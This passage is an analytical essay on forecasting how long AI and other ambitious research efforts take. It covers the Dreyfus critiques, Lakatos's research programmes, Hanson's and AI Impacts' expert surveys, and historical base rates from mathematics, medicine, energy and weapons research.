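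The philosopher Bernard Williams questioned whether intelligence has to arrive all at once. Dreyfus had argued that it is not "a piecemeal affair", because a machine that can discuss toy blocks but has no idea of wanting or giving does not have a small share of human intelligence. Williams replied in the 1974 exchange that simpler organisms also act intelligently, and that Dreyfus's arguments about the unity of human culture did not obviously apply to them. Williams's reply is a good reason to believe that intermediate stages exist, since evolution passed through some of them, but we can't tell from it whether a particular program is at one.

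Other replies attacked Dreyfus's specific claims. Seymour Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked the idea that a computer-controlled mechanical arm could not be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong. Claims like this are at least easy to check, so a critic who makes several of them gives both sides a way to find out who is right.

### Signs that a route exists

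If dead ends often start well, we need to look for successes that a dead end would be unlikely to produce.

It is a good sign when researchers have split the goal into parts, solved some, and can name the rest. Fusion researchers, for example, can report separately on the plasma and on the materials around it. But counting the solved parts can mislead, because researchers tend to leave the hard ones until last, as happened in the machine translation work Bar-Hillel described.

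The parts also have to fit together. Around 1970 Terry Winograd at MIT wrote SHRDLU, a program that obeyed typed commands about a simulated world of blocks. Researchers hoped to make such "microworlds" more realistic and then combine them. Dreyfus and Dreyfus argue in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* that this failed because a real domain such as business or the theatre depends on the common sense that the microworlds left out. When Eugene Charniak, also at MIT, tried to write a program that could understand one episode of a children's story, he had to deal with owning, giving and wanting almost at once. A list of parts is therefore much better evidence that a field is on track once someone has made a few of them work together.

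We should also ask whether gains carry over to tasks the researchers didn't choose. In 1957 the Logic Theorist, a program by Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon, proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, a work on the foundations of mathematics. It used rules of thumb to guide its search, and Simon came to see such rules as central to human problem-solving. But a program by the logician Hao Wang then proved all 52 theorems in under five minutes without any rules of thumb. Since a machine could prove the theorems with little resembling human thought, success on them was weak evidence about the rest of intelligence. Outsiders can run a stronger test by choosing new tasks after the researchers have finished the program.

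This matters most where rare cases together make up a large share of the total. Nautilus' *Common Sense, the Turing Test, and the Quest for Real AI* distinguishes skills that people can build up from simple cases, such as walking, from "long-tailed" ones, where starting with the common cases works badly. If 20 common situations make up 80 percent of what a driver meets, and 100,000 rare ones share the other 20 percent equally, a car programmed for the 20 common situations can handle 80 percent of its driving. Programming it for another 1,000 situations, 50 times as many, adds only 0.2 percentage points. The early results were real, but further progress requires a method that can handle situations it wasn't prepared for.

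A third thing to look for is a known relation between what researchers put in and what they get out. Quantum engineers have a formula like this for the surface code. At a physical error rate of 0.1 percent, each step up in code size cuts the logical error rate tenfold, but at 0.5 percent each step only halves it. An engineer can use the formula to work out how large a machine must be, then build a small one and check whether the errors fall as predicted.

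The relation between effort and results can also reveal a dead end. Lighthill blamed many of AI's disappointments on the "combinatorial explosion", in which the number of possibilities multiplies at every step. If a chess program considers 30 moves at each turn, looking ten turns ahead means examining about 590 trillion sequences, and looking one turn further takes 30 times as much computing. Faster computers alone therefore help little. But if the program could safely ignore all but six moves at each turn, looking ten turns ahead would involve only about 60 million sequences. Dreyfus agreed with Lighthill's conclusion but objected that researchers might soon find better ways to discard moves. A relation between effort and results holds only for a given method, and only as far as someone has tested it. Even a very regular relation doesn't show that the progress being measured leads to the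 goal.

### Progressive and degenerating programmes

The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed judging a line of research by its whole record. In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968), he described a research programme as a series of theories that share a *hard core* of central claims. When a prediction fails, scientists change the additional assumptions around the core, which he called the *protective belt*.

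He illustrated this with an imaginary planet that strays from the path predicted by Newton's laws. A Newtonian keeps the laws, which belong to the hard core, and suggests that an unseen planet is pulling on the first one. He calculates where the unseen planet must be and asks for a bigger telescope. If astronomers find it there, the failed prediction has led to a discovery. If they don't, he may propose that a cloud of dust is hiding it and send a satellite to look for the cloud.

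Lakatos considers all of this legitimate as long as the programme is *progressive*, meaning that each new theory predicts more than the last one did and some of the new predictions come true. A programme is *degenerating* if the changes only explain away failures.

An unexplained failure is therefore not enough to condemn a programme. If the Earth moves around the Sun, nearby stars should appear to shift slightly over the year. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, nobody detected this shift for nearly three centuries after Copernicus published his theory in 1543. By the time astronomers measured it in 1838, they had long accepted the theory on other grounds. Astronomers also knew for decades that Mercury's orbit did not fit Newton's laws, but they kept the laws until Einstein gave them a better theory. Lakatos thought they were right to keep them, because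 every theory faces some counterexamples and scientists should abandon a theory only for a better one.

Lakatos was writing about theories, but we can adapt his test to a field trying to build something. The hard core becomes the belief that a general approach will work, and the protective belt becomes the particular designs. We can ask whether each new design does things its builders predicted and earlier designs could not do, or whether the builders mostly have new explanations for why the last one fell short.

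The Dreyfus brothers applied the test to AI in the late 1980s. They called the attempt to build intelligence out of symbols and rules a perfect example of a degenerating programme. Researchers had gone from general problem-solvers to microworlds and then to elaborate ways of storing everyday knowledge, and each time they had failed to reproduce common sense. Marvin Minsky of MIT had predicted that the problem of AI would be substantially solved within a generation. Five years later, he called it one of the hardest problems science had ever undertaken.

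Lakatos's test does not tell anyone when to abandon a degenerating programme, because he allowed that such a programme could recover. The history of neural networks, the main rival to symbolic AI, shows why he was right. In the 1950s Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, a simple network that learned to sort patterns from examples. In 1969 Minsky and Papert published a proof that a perceptron with one layer would need absurdly many components to tell whether the number of lit points in an image was odd or even. Their proof did not cover networks with more layers, and they offered only their "intuitive judgment" that extending the idea would lead nowhere.

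By 1970 only a few poorly funded groups still worked on neural networks. Anyone applying Lakatos's test then would probably have called Rosenblatt's programme degenerating and Minsky's progressive. By the late 1980s the same test might well have given the opposite result. The leading AI systems are now based on neural networks with many layers.

The test is therefore more useful for dividing a budget among several approaches than for deciding whether to close one down. A bad decade is a reason to give a programme less money, but paying a few people to continue is a small expense compared with losing an approach that would have worked later.

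### Uncertain fields and confused ones

In *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Rick Korzekwa (2022) found that experts had disagreed until the last moment about which methods would work in nearly every major advance he looked at closely. He suggests that outsiders are often mistaken when they take strong disagreement about how to reach a field's goal as a sign that the people in it are lost.

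Korzekwa distinguishes uncertainty from confusion. In the cases he studied, the experts seemed to agree on the outlines of the problem and mostly knew what they did not know. Researchers working on penicillin disagreed about whether it would dissolve, how stable it was, and how well it would treat patients. Alexander Fleming, who discovered it, insisted that it was suitable only for surface infections, while Howard Florey and Ernst Chain developed it as an injection. But they all accepted that the mould made a substance that stopped bacteria from growing. Korzekwa tentatively concluded that research communities have produced important advances while uncertain, but not while confused.

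He warned that he had not rigorously checked any of his patterns and did not know how to define the difference between uncertainty and confusion more precisely. His examples also came largely from a project on sudden jumps in technology, so they may not represent technologies that improved gradually.

Survivorship bias is a further problem. Suppose nine in ten research fields are uncertain and one in ten is confused. Uncertain fields would then produce about nine in ten breakthroughs even if confusion did not make a breakthrough less likely. Testing whether it does would require studying the fields that failed as well as those that succeeded.

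Powered flight may be a counterexample even among the successes. When a reader pointed out that experts were still arguing about how birds soar when the first aeroplanes flew, Korzekwa agreed that the case might not fit. He said he did not know much about it, but his impression was that everyone had been pretty confused about flight in 1903. In 1901 the Wright brothers tested model wings in a wind tunnel and measured which shapes gave the most lift, so they did not need to settle the argument about birds. Builders who can measure what works can sometimes succeed before anyone has a good theory.

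Some older arguments about AI amount to saying that the field is confused. In the 1974 exchange, the philosopher John Haugeland suggested that the brain might not consist of separate working parts, and that a science of the mind might need a conceptual revolution like the one that transformed physics in the seventeenth century. McCarthy was far more hopeful about AI, but his range of 5 to 500 years reflected a similar worry.

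Outsiders could test whether a field is confused or only uncertain by asking a dozen experts, separately, to list the main problems it must still solve to reach its goal. If the lists largely agree and the experts differ only about the solutions, the field is uncertain. If the lists have little in common, the field is probably confused, and estimates of how far it is from its goal will depend heavily on which expert gives them.

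## Estimating how much of the distance is covered

Experts who agree on what a field still has to solve may also be able to estimate how far it has come. The economist Robin Hanson, who worked on AI at Lockheed and NASA from 1985 to 1993, built a forecasting method on such estimates. He asks people who have worked in one part of AI for 20 years how much of the distance to human-level ability their subfield covered in that time, and whether the pace changed. If a subfield covered 10 percent in 20 years, the whole distance would take 200 years at the same pace, so 180 years remain.

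Hanson began in 2012 with his own specialty, the use of probability in AI. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he put its progress over the previous twenty years at 5 to 10 percent of the distance, with no noticeable acceleration. The most impressive demonstration he had seen at a recent conference was a program that wrote sentences about short videos. Human judges rated 26.7 percent of its sentences true, and only 7.9 percent both true and about something salient in the video. Hanson thought this was good work on a very hard problem. If his estimate was typical of AI, he wrote, the field probably had at least a century to go, and maybe a great many centuries.

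### Hanson's survey

Over the next five years, Hanson asked researchers he met at conferences and workshops the same question. The table lists the answers collected in AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* and how much time would remain, from the year of each answer, if progress continued at a constant pace.

| Year | Respondent | Subfield | Share covered in 20 years | Change of pace | Years left |
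|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A few conference attendees | Probability in AI | 5–10% | None | 180–380 |
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None | 380 |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | None | 180 |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | Not given | Over 1,980 |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Language processing | 20% | Not given | 80 |
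| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | Not given | 0 |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster | Over 1,980 |
| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early human vision | 5% | Slower | 380 |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower | 180 |
| 2015 | Margaret Boden | None in particular | 5% | Not given | 380 |
| 2015 | David Kelley | Big data analysis | 5% | Faster | 380 |
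| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Faster | 180 |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Constraint satisfaction | Already past human level | Not given | 0 |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Faster | 380 |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | Not given | Over 3,980 |

Nine of the fifteen entries fall between 5 and 10 percent. Only nine of the fifteen include a view on the pace, and of those, four report acceleration, three no change and two a slowdown.

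AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) extrapolates each of these answers at a constant pace and assumes that AI as a whole will reach human level when the median subfield does. The resulting forecast is 372 years from 2020.

The forecast of 372 years is less precise than it looks. If 20 years of work had covered 5 percent of the distance by 2012, as Mitchell answered, the whole distance would take 400 years at that pace. Subtracting those 20 years and the 8 years from 2012 to 2020 leaves 372. If the typical respondent had said 4 percent instead, the forecast would have been 472 years, and it is hard to believe that anyone can tell 4 percent of the way to human-level analogy-making from 5 percent.

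### How much depends on the pace

The assumption of a constant pace matters even more. Suppose a field has covered 5 percent of the distance in 20 years. At a constant pace, the other 95 percent will take 19 times as long, or 380 years.

Now suppose the pace has been doubling every five years and continues to double. The field then covers one unit in its first five years, two in the next five, then four, then eight. Those 15 units are the 5 percent covered so far, so the full distance is 300 units. After *t* years the field has covered 2^(*t*/5) − 1 units, which reaches 300 when *t* is about 41. Twenty of those years have passed, so about 21 are left.

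The same calculation works for gentler changes of pace:

| Pace | Covered in first decade | Covered in second decade | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every 20 years | 2.9% | 2.1% | Never arrives |
| Constant | 2.5% | 2.5% | 380 |
| Doubles every 20 years | 2.1% | 2.9% | 68 |
| Doubles every 10 years | 1.7% | 3.3% | 39 |
| Doubles every 5 years | 1.0% | 4.0% | 21 |

A researcher whose field covered 2.1 percent of the distance in one decade and 2.9 percent in the next could report no noticeable acceleration. Yet if that trend continues, the field has 68 years left, compared with 380 at a constant pace. If the two decades were swapped, progress would slow so quickly that the field would never get beyond 10 percent. The method therefore relies on people remembering a difference of less than one percentage point between decades, and their answers can change the forecast from 68 years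 to never.

If the pace of progress doubled every five years, people would notice, because more than half of the progress over twenty years would have come in the last five. Hanson's 2012 respondents saw no such acceleration, so the 21-year figure does not follow from their answers. But the example shows why having covered little of the distance is weak evidence that a goal is far off, since this imaginary field has covered less than 6 percent of it halfway through the 41 years it needs.

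### Larger surveys

Hanson's respondents were people he had met. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* was more systematic and put a version of his question to machine-learning researchers. It asked how long they had worked in their area and how far the area had progressed since they started, as a fraction of the distance from where it stood then to roughly human-level ability. The extrapolations used 107 of the 111 answers, leaving out those that put a subfield at or beyond human level.

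| Answers used | Median years to human level, from 2020 |
|---|---|
| Hanson's survey | 372 |
| 2016 survey, all answers | 36 |
| At least 20 years in the subfield (8 people) | 142 |
| At least 10 years (38 people) | 86 |
| Less than 10 years (69 people) | 24 |
| Machine learning as a whole | 32 |
| Narrower subfields | 44 |

Respondents' experience explains part of the tenfold gap between the two surveys. Hanson questioned only people with 20 years in their subfield, and restricting the 2016 survey in the same way raises its median from 36 years to 142. A large difference remains, but the restricted group has only eight people, so a few different answers could have changed its median a lot.

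AI Impacts suggests that veterans' answers may imply longer waits because most of the progress was recent, so newcomers saw only the fast years. In the 2016 survey, 67 percent of respondents said progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field. But acceleration can't easily explain the whole difference. Even if the pace had doubled every five years, someone who had seen only the last five would have seen about twice the average pace of the last twenty, which would cut the implied wait by about half. The newcomers' median wait was one sixth of the veterans'.

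AI Impacts also suggests that newer researchers overrate recent progress. A habit of giving round numbers could also make their forecasts shorter. Someone who thinks her field has made modest progress may say "10 percent" whether she has worked in it for five years or for twenty. At a constant pace, that answer leaves 45 years in the first case and 180 in the second, so the forecast would depend heavily on how long she has worked in the field.

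The surveys also covered different subjects. Hanson's list includes analogical reasoning and knowledge representation, which nobody in the 2016 survey named as their area. He also told people to judge their field as researchers had conceived it twenty years earlier, arguing that they could otherwise define it in hindsight around whatever had gone well. The 2016 question had no such instruction, so respondents could leave out problems that researchers had since dropped.

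The median estimate of the time to reach human level was 12 years shorter for machine learning as a whole than for a typical part of it. This is puzzling, because the whole should take longer if it can't reach human level until its parts do. Respondents may have pictured something less demanding for the whole field. The comparison also needs some caution because the reported sizes of the two groups add up to 139 people, more than the 107 whose answers went into the main calculation.

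Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report a median projection of 19 years from a 2023 version of the question. The formula in their appendix divides the years worked by the share covered, which gives the total time from when a respondent started until the goal is reached. If they didn't subtract the years already worked, the time left would be shorter than 19 years. The typical respondent had spent only five years in their area, so this result is weak evidence of what Hanson's veterans would have said.

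### Why not just ask for a date?

Hanson knew that researchers usually give much earlier dates when asked directly when human-level AI will arrive. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 AI Impacts interview, he explained why he trusts his own question more. He said that people rely on simple theories and neglect messy details when they think about something distant and abstract, but see the difficulties when they think about a particular thing close at hand. Most people expect to have a happy marriage, but they are less sure how next week will go with the person they are seeing. A researcher who has spent 20 years on a set of problems knows which are still unsolved.

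He also pointed out that the direct answers are inconsistent. Researchers in the 2016 survey gave much later dates for machines that could do every occupation than for machines that could do every task, although the two should arrive at about the same time.

The later surveys only partly support Hanson. When his question was asked in 2016, the median extrapolation was 36 years from 2020, the same as the median direct answer, which suggests that the form of the question did not produce the long forecasts. Those came from the veterans. Yet when Grace and colleagues asked for dates in 2023, time in the field made no significant difference to the answers. Hanson could reply that veterans, too, fall back on simple theories when they are asked for a date. But we would also expect the 2023 result if veterans and newcomers held the same views and their extrapolations differed because their careers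 differed in length.

Hanson's question is better than counting the years without success for judging whether a breakthrough could come early. Someone who knows only that a breakthrough takes 200 years on average might give it a 0.5 percent chance of arriving next year. Hanson argued that if progress consists mostly of many small advances and the field is only halfway, the chance of finishing in the next five years is much lower than that reasoning suggests. He based this on the history of innovation, where a few large steps usually account for only a small part of total progress. An estimate of the distance left can rule out an early breakthrough only if it is roughly right and no single discovery can cover most of that distance.

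### Distance without a unit

That estimate is hard to get right when nobody has said what 5 percent of the way to human-level analogical reasoning means. Peter Norvig, then at Google, told Hanson that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from "not usable to usable" in twenty years. That is useful information, but converting it into a percentage requires judging how much of the total distance lies between "not usable" and "usable."

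Even a field with an excellent measure runs into this problem. In fusion, Wurzel and Hsu's figures show the triple product rising from 2 × 10¹⁶ in 1969 to 2.4 × 10¹⁹ in 1978, when breakeven needed about 10²¹. In ordinary units, the field had covered 2.4 percent of the distance in nine years and would need another 366 at the same pace. If we count each tenfold increase as an equal step, it had covered 66 percent and had about five years left. By 1995 the best tokamak had reached 79 percent of the target. The first estimate was therefore far too pessimistic and the second too optimistic, and no one could have known from the data up to 1978 which scale to use.

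An AI researcher who says a subfield has covered 5 percent of the distance to its goal has chosen a scale, probably without noticing. A researcher who counts solved problems could give a very different answer about the same subfield from one who measures how often programs fail.

The last part of the distance may also be the hardest, as Bar-Hillel found in machine translation. In that case, assuming a constant pace makes the goal look closer than it is, and correcting only for acceleration can lead to underestimating the time left.

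Progress in subfields is also hard to convert into an estimate for general intelligence. Going by Hanson's list, AGI would be 80 years away from the date of the answer if it needed only the fastest unfinished subfield, and nearly 4,000 years away if it needed all of them. Grace and colleagues point out that no particular proportion of subfields has to reach human level before AGI arrives. Some subfields, such as speech recognition, are named after a task, and others, such as reinforcement learning, after a method. If one method turned out to work for every task, the other methods could stay unfinished for ever.

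### What keeps the pace constant

Even a constant pace of progress needs something to sustain it, such as falling hardware costs. Researchers in the 2016 survey were told that the cost of computing hardware had fallen by a factor of 20 in ten years, and were asked how much less progress AI would have made if the cost had fallen by only a factor of 5. The median answer was 50 percent less. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the median answer to almost the same question was 60 percent.

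If the researchers are right, progress could continue at the old pace for another 380 years only if computing costs kept falling for that long. A twentyfold fall every decade for 380 years would be a total improvement of about 3 × 10⁴⁹, which is about a fifth of the number of atoms in the Earth. No physical technology could plausibly improve that much. So either the pace will drop when hardware stops improving, or AI will reach human level long before computing has improved by that amount. Human brains run on about 20 watts, so it seems much more likely to me that AI will get there early than that it needs anything close to 10⁴⁹ times as much computing. But someone who thinks AI is short of ideas rather than computing power can reject the premise that progress depends on falling costs, and the survey answers were only rough guesses about a hypothetical past.

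### The subfields since 2012

The forecasts for language have been the least accurate. At a constant pace, Cardie's 20 percent in 2013 would have become about 33 percent by 2026, and language systems would reach human level in 2093. The same calculation from Kautz's answer gives 2196. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reports that AI started writing high-school essays in 2022, and the machine translation that Norvig called usable now handles everyday prose well. There is no agreed scale for updating Cardie's answer, but 33 percent seems too low for such systems.

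Robotics moved more slowly. Dollar had estimated progress there at under 1 percent and Legault at 5 percent, and when Asterisk reviewed the 2016 survey's predictions in 2023, AI still could not fold laundry. So the specialists were right that some subfields had much further to go than others, even where assuming a constant pace predicted the dates poorly.

Knowledge representation is harder to score. In 1992 it largely meant writing down what people know in a formal language that a program could reason with. By Hanson's rule we should judge the field as researchers conceived it then, and by that standard it may have advanced little. But there is now much less reason to want it to advance, because language models do part of the same job by learning a great deal of everyday knowledge from text, without anyone formalizing it.

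The 2012 respondents may still have judged the previous twenty years correctly. Hanson had said that past experience is a good guide only while the problems, tools, people and incentives stay similar. In 2019 he thought they had stayed similar and still expected human-level AI to be at least a century away, but the tools had already begun to change, at least for language.

The answers about pace in his own survey contained a hint of this. Everyone who answered in 2012 reported no acceleration. Four of the six later answers that mentioned pace reported acceleration, which Kelley, Kautz and Legault placed within the previous five years. They still put the share of the distance covered at 5 or 10 percent, so the extrapolated dates barely moved.

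Asking separately about the last five years would have shown the change in pace. If 6 of Kautz's 10 percentage points had come in those years, the recent pace would have been 1.2 points a year. At that pace, the remaining distance would take 75 years instead of 180, even without further acceleration.

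## How long past breakthroughs took

Someone who distrusts estimates of how far a field is from its goal can take the outside view and look at how long other ambitious efforts took. Researchers have collected durations for technologies, mathematical problems, medical treatments and energy products, with medians ranging from 24 to 117 years. Much of that spread comes from differences in what researchers counted as the start and the finish.

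### Davidson's list

Davidson compiled his list with AGI in mind. It appears in *Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, a supplement to his report.

| Achievement | Start | Finish | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | 1930, strong nuclear force unknown | 1945, first bombs | 15 |
| Understanding DNA | 1927, role in heredity unknown | 1957, link between DNA, RNA and proteins understood | 30 |
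| Antibiotics | 1900, treatments mostly folklore | 1962, most of today's classes on the market | 62 |
| Flight | 1900, no sustained powered flight | 1969, moon landing and jumbo jet | 69 |
| Computing | 1945, first general-purpose digital computer | 2015, over 3 billion people online | 70 |
| Particle physics | 1895, electron unknown | 1970, Standard Model of particles and forces | 75 |
| Electrification | 1880, beginning in the US and Britain | 1960, process complete | 80 |
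| Chemical elements | 1789, Lavoisier's definition of an element | 1871, Mendeleev's periodic table | 82 |
| Manipulating DNA | 1927, as above | 2020, fast sequencing and gene editing | 93 |
| Solar power | 1881, first solar panel | 2017, 2.6 percent of the world's electricity | 136 |
| Steam power | 1712, first commercial engine | 1860, 80 percent of US power | 148 |

Davidson counts 11 examples with a median of 75 years, which is what these dates give if DNA research counts twice.

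Four of the entries (computing, electrification, solar and steam) start when a working device already existed, so they measure how long an invention took to spread. Their median is 108 years. The other seven are closer to what people usually mean by a breakthrough, and their median is 69 years. Even among those seven, the end date can be set late. If the entry for flight ended with the Wright brothers' first powered flight in 1903, it would shrink from 69 years to 3, although the overall median would still be 75.

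Few of these efforts had a fixed goal at the start, either. Chemists in 1789 were not trying to produce a periodic table, and physicists in 1895 could not have aimed at a theory of forces that had not yet been discovered. Davidson chose the endpoints afterwards, at places where the progress looked impressive. AI researchers set their goal in advance, and Davidson accepts that such goals may be harder to reach than whatever a field discovers by exploring freely. He presents the list as an aid to intuition and does not claim that it is complete.

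### Mathematical conjectures

Breakthroughs in mathematics are much easier to date, because we can count the years from a conjecture's publication to its proof or disproof. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) lists conjectures that mathematicians have proved since 1960. The Adams conjecture of 1963 took 8 years to prove, the Weil conjectures of 1949 took 24, the Burnside conjecture of 1902 took 60, and the Heawood conjecture of 1890 took 78.

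A list like this leaves out every conjecture that is still open. Statisticians can include the open ones with the *Kaplan–Meier method*, which they also use to estimate how long patients survive when some are still alive at the end of a study.

Suppose mathematicians have solved three problems, after 10, 30 and 60 years, and two others are still open after 20 and 80 years. The median for the solved problems is 30 years. To include the open ones, we go through the solutions in order and ask what share of the problems that had reached that age unsolved fell at that point:

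1. At 10 years, one problem in five falls, so 80 percent remain open.
2. The problem that has been open for 20 years then drops out, because nobody knows whether it will survive to 30.
3. At 30 years, one of the remaining three falls. That leaves two thirds of 80 percent, or 53 percent.
4. At 60 years, one of the remaining two falls, leaving 27 percent.

The share still open first drops below half at 60 years, so the median is 60, twice the figure from the solved problems alone.

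AI Impacts applied this method to conjectures it had collected from Wikipedia in 2014 and checked again in 2020 (Bergal, *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*). The results closely fit a constant chance of resolution of about 1 in 170 each year, with a median time to resolution of 117 years.

In a similar study, *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, Hisano and Sornette (2012) estimated a shorter wait. They used 144 conjectures from Wikipedia, 60 solved and 84 open. Their best estimate was that a conjecture has a 1 percent chance of being solved each year, which makes the average wait 100 years and the median 69. They also tried three other distributions, in which the annual chance varies with a problem's age, but could not show that any of the four fitted better than the rest. They judged that they had too little data, from a process that had changed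 too much over time, to draw a meaningful conclusion.

Growth in the number of conjectures makes solved problems especially misleading. Hisano and Sornette estimated that the number of new conjectures grew by about 2 percent a year, roughly in step with the world's population. Mathematicians posed relatively few conjectures a century ago, so relatively few can have taken a century to solve. If every conjecture had a 1 percent chance of being solved each year, the median time to a solution would be 69 years. But among the problems solved so far, the number at each duration would fall by about 3 percent for every extra year (1 percent because fewer problems stay unsolved that long, and 2 percent because fewer were posed that early), so their median would be only 23 years. Someone who studied only solved problems would think mathematics moved three times as fast as it does, even if every date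 were correct.

The P versus NP problem, which is still open, asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. In 2010 Samuel Arbesman and Rachel Courtland looked at how long 18 solved problems had taken and estimated a roughly 50 percent chance that someone would settle P versus NP by 2024. Hisano and Sornette put the chance at 41 percent, which they considered the same order of magnitude.

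Stephen Cook posed the problem in 1971. A problem with a 1 percent chance of being solved each year has a 41 percent chance of being solved within 53 years, so it is mildly surprising that nobody had solved this one by 2024. But by 2012 it had already gone unsolved for 41 years. At the same annual chance, it had only about an 11 percent chance of being solved in the remaining 12 years, so the lack of a solution by 2024 is unsurprising when judged from 2012.

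Both studies also depend on which conjectures people remember. A conjecture that someone proves within a year seldom becomes famous, and Hisano and Sornette suspected that their list was missing many that took between a few years and a few decades to prove. Those omissions make mathematics look slower than it is. Bergal points out that people may also be more likely to remember an old conjecture if someone eventually solved it, which would bias the results in the other direction.

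The annual chance may also be changing. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, 87 years after Ott-Heinrich Keller posed it in 1939. Fortune (2026) reports that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard called the result "very exciting" and saw it as a sign of what language models might eventually do in mathematics.

If about 80 famous conjectures were open and each had a 1 in 170 chance of being resolved each year, we would expect one resolution about every two years, so a single counterexample is little evidence of a faster rate. Results on less famous problems are better evidence. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that many mathematicians see AI's recent advances, including solutions to several problems posed by Paul Erdős, as a phase transition. The time it took to resolve conjectures over the past four centuries may be a poor guide to the next ten years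 of mathematics.

### Medical treatments

Contopoulos-Ioannidis, Alexiou and colleagues (2008) measured how long treatments took to get from the laboratory to prominence. They chose treatments that at least one study with 1,000 or more citations had claimed were effective. They counted from when someone first published a way to make or isolate the substance, or received a patent on it, to the earliest highly cited study. Science-Based Medicine's *The life cycle of translational research* quotes their definitions. The median was 24 years, and the middle half of the treatments took between 14 and 44 years. When they counted from the first substance of the same type instead, the median rose to 27 years.

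The durations in this study end with a famous claim, which may turn out to be false. Later research contradicted some of the claims or found smaller benefits, and those treatments had taken a median of 44 years, compared with 17 for the rest. Vitamin E, for example, had been available for decades before studies in the 1990s claimed implausibly large benefits. Because some of the longest durations end with a mistaken claim, 17 years is the better figure for how long a successful treatment takes.

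Many people in medical research quote a delay of 17 years, but they do not always mean the same interval. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The Answer Is 17 Years, What Is the Question*, reviewed 23 papers that measured delays in medical research. Few were comparable, because they measured different things at different points.

### Energy technologies

In *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take*, Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018) kept their definitions as uniform as they could across 13 products, including power stations, batteries, lights, cars and televisions. They measured the time from the first laboratory test of a prototype until the number in use, or the installed capacity for power generation, reached 20 percent of its peak.

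The 13 products took between 20 years (the liquid-crystal television) and 69 years (the car), with a median of 32. The four ways of generating electricity had a median of 43 years, compared with 27 for the nine other products. Gross and colleagues suggest that the electricity technologies took longer because power stations last for decades, so their owners replace them slowly, and because engineers need time to build larger versions.

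These timelines start later than most people would expect. Gross and colleagues date solar power from the silicon cell that Bell Laboratories tested in 1954, although scientists had established the underlying effect in selenium in the late 1870s. Davidson starts in 1881, which makes the timeline 73 years longer.

The end point used to measure these timelines can also change. For products still spreading, Gross and colleagues used the latest available figure in place of the peak. If a product's use later triples, the level that counts as 20 percent of the peak triples too, and the product will have reached that level later than they reported. They note that this may make the newer technologies look faster than they were.

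### Three slow cases and a fast one

In popular examples of slow and fast breakthroughs, the time taken also depends heavily on the chosen start date. George Cayley sketched an aircraft with fixed wings and a separate means of propulsion in 1799, and the Wright brothers flew 104 years later. In 1917 Albert Einstein described *stimulated emission*, in which light triggers atoms to release more light of the same kind, and Theodore Maiman built the first laser in 1960. Einstein predicted gravitational waves (ripples in space and time) in 1916, and physicists detected them in 2015. Nuclear fission led to a bomb much faster. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission in December 1938, and the United States tested a bomb in July 1945.

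The comparison looks different if we give every case both an early start and a late one:

| Breakthrough | Early start | Years | Late start | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powered flight, 1903 | Cayley's design, 1799 | 104 | The Wrights begin work, 1899 | 4 |
| Laser, 1960 | Einstein's theory, 1917 | 43 | Published design for a laser, 1958 | 2 |
| Gravitational waves, 2015 | Einstein's prediction, 1916 | 99 | Construction of the LIGO detectors begins, 1994 | 21 |
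| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Discovery of radioactivity, 1896 | 49 | Discovery of fission, 1938 | 7 |

The bomb took longer than the laser whether we count from early or late starts for both, and it also took longer than the aeroplane if we count from late starts. It seems exceptionally fast only when we count from a late start for the bomb and early starts for the others.

But some of the difference is real. For most of the 43 years between Einstein's theory and the laser, hardly anyone was trying to build one. Cayley had no engine light enough to lift an aircraft, and for decades after him only a few enthusiasts worked on the problem. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, and physicists knew within months of the discovery of fission that a chain reaction might be possible. We can learn little about how hard a breakthrough was from the number of years it took unless we also know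 how many people were working on it and whether they had the parts they needed.

### Project Hindsight and TRACES

In the 1960s, two US government agencies traced recent innovations back to the research behind them. Their results differed partly because they looked back over different lengths of time.

The Department of Defense wanted to know whether its research had been worthwhile. *Project Hindsight* (1969), a report by the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, describes how teams studied the history of 20 weapon systems and other military equipment, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles. They compared each system with its predecessor, identified the new technology and traced it to 710 events in which someone had a novel idea and tested it. Basic research commissioned to solve a specific problem reached a weapon about nine years after it was conceived. Some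 of the research done simply to extend knowledge took 20 years or more.

The National Science Foundation, which funds a great deal of basic research, sponsored the other study, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968). *TRACES* covers five innovations: the oral contraceptive pill, the video tape recorder, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (materials used in computer memory) and matrix isolation, a technique for trapping and studying reactive molecules. All five originated in research with no practical mission. According to an article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2019), the researchers traced some lines of work back to the 1850s. About 70 percent of the events they found were research with no practical mission, which was most frequent 20 to 30 years before the innovation.

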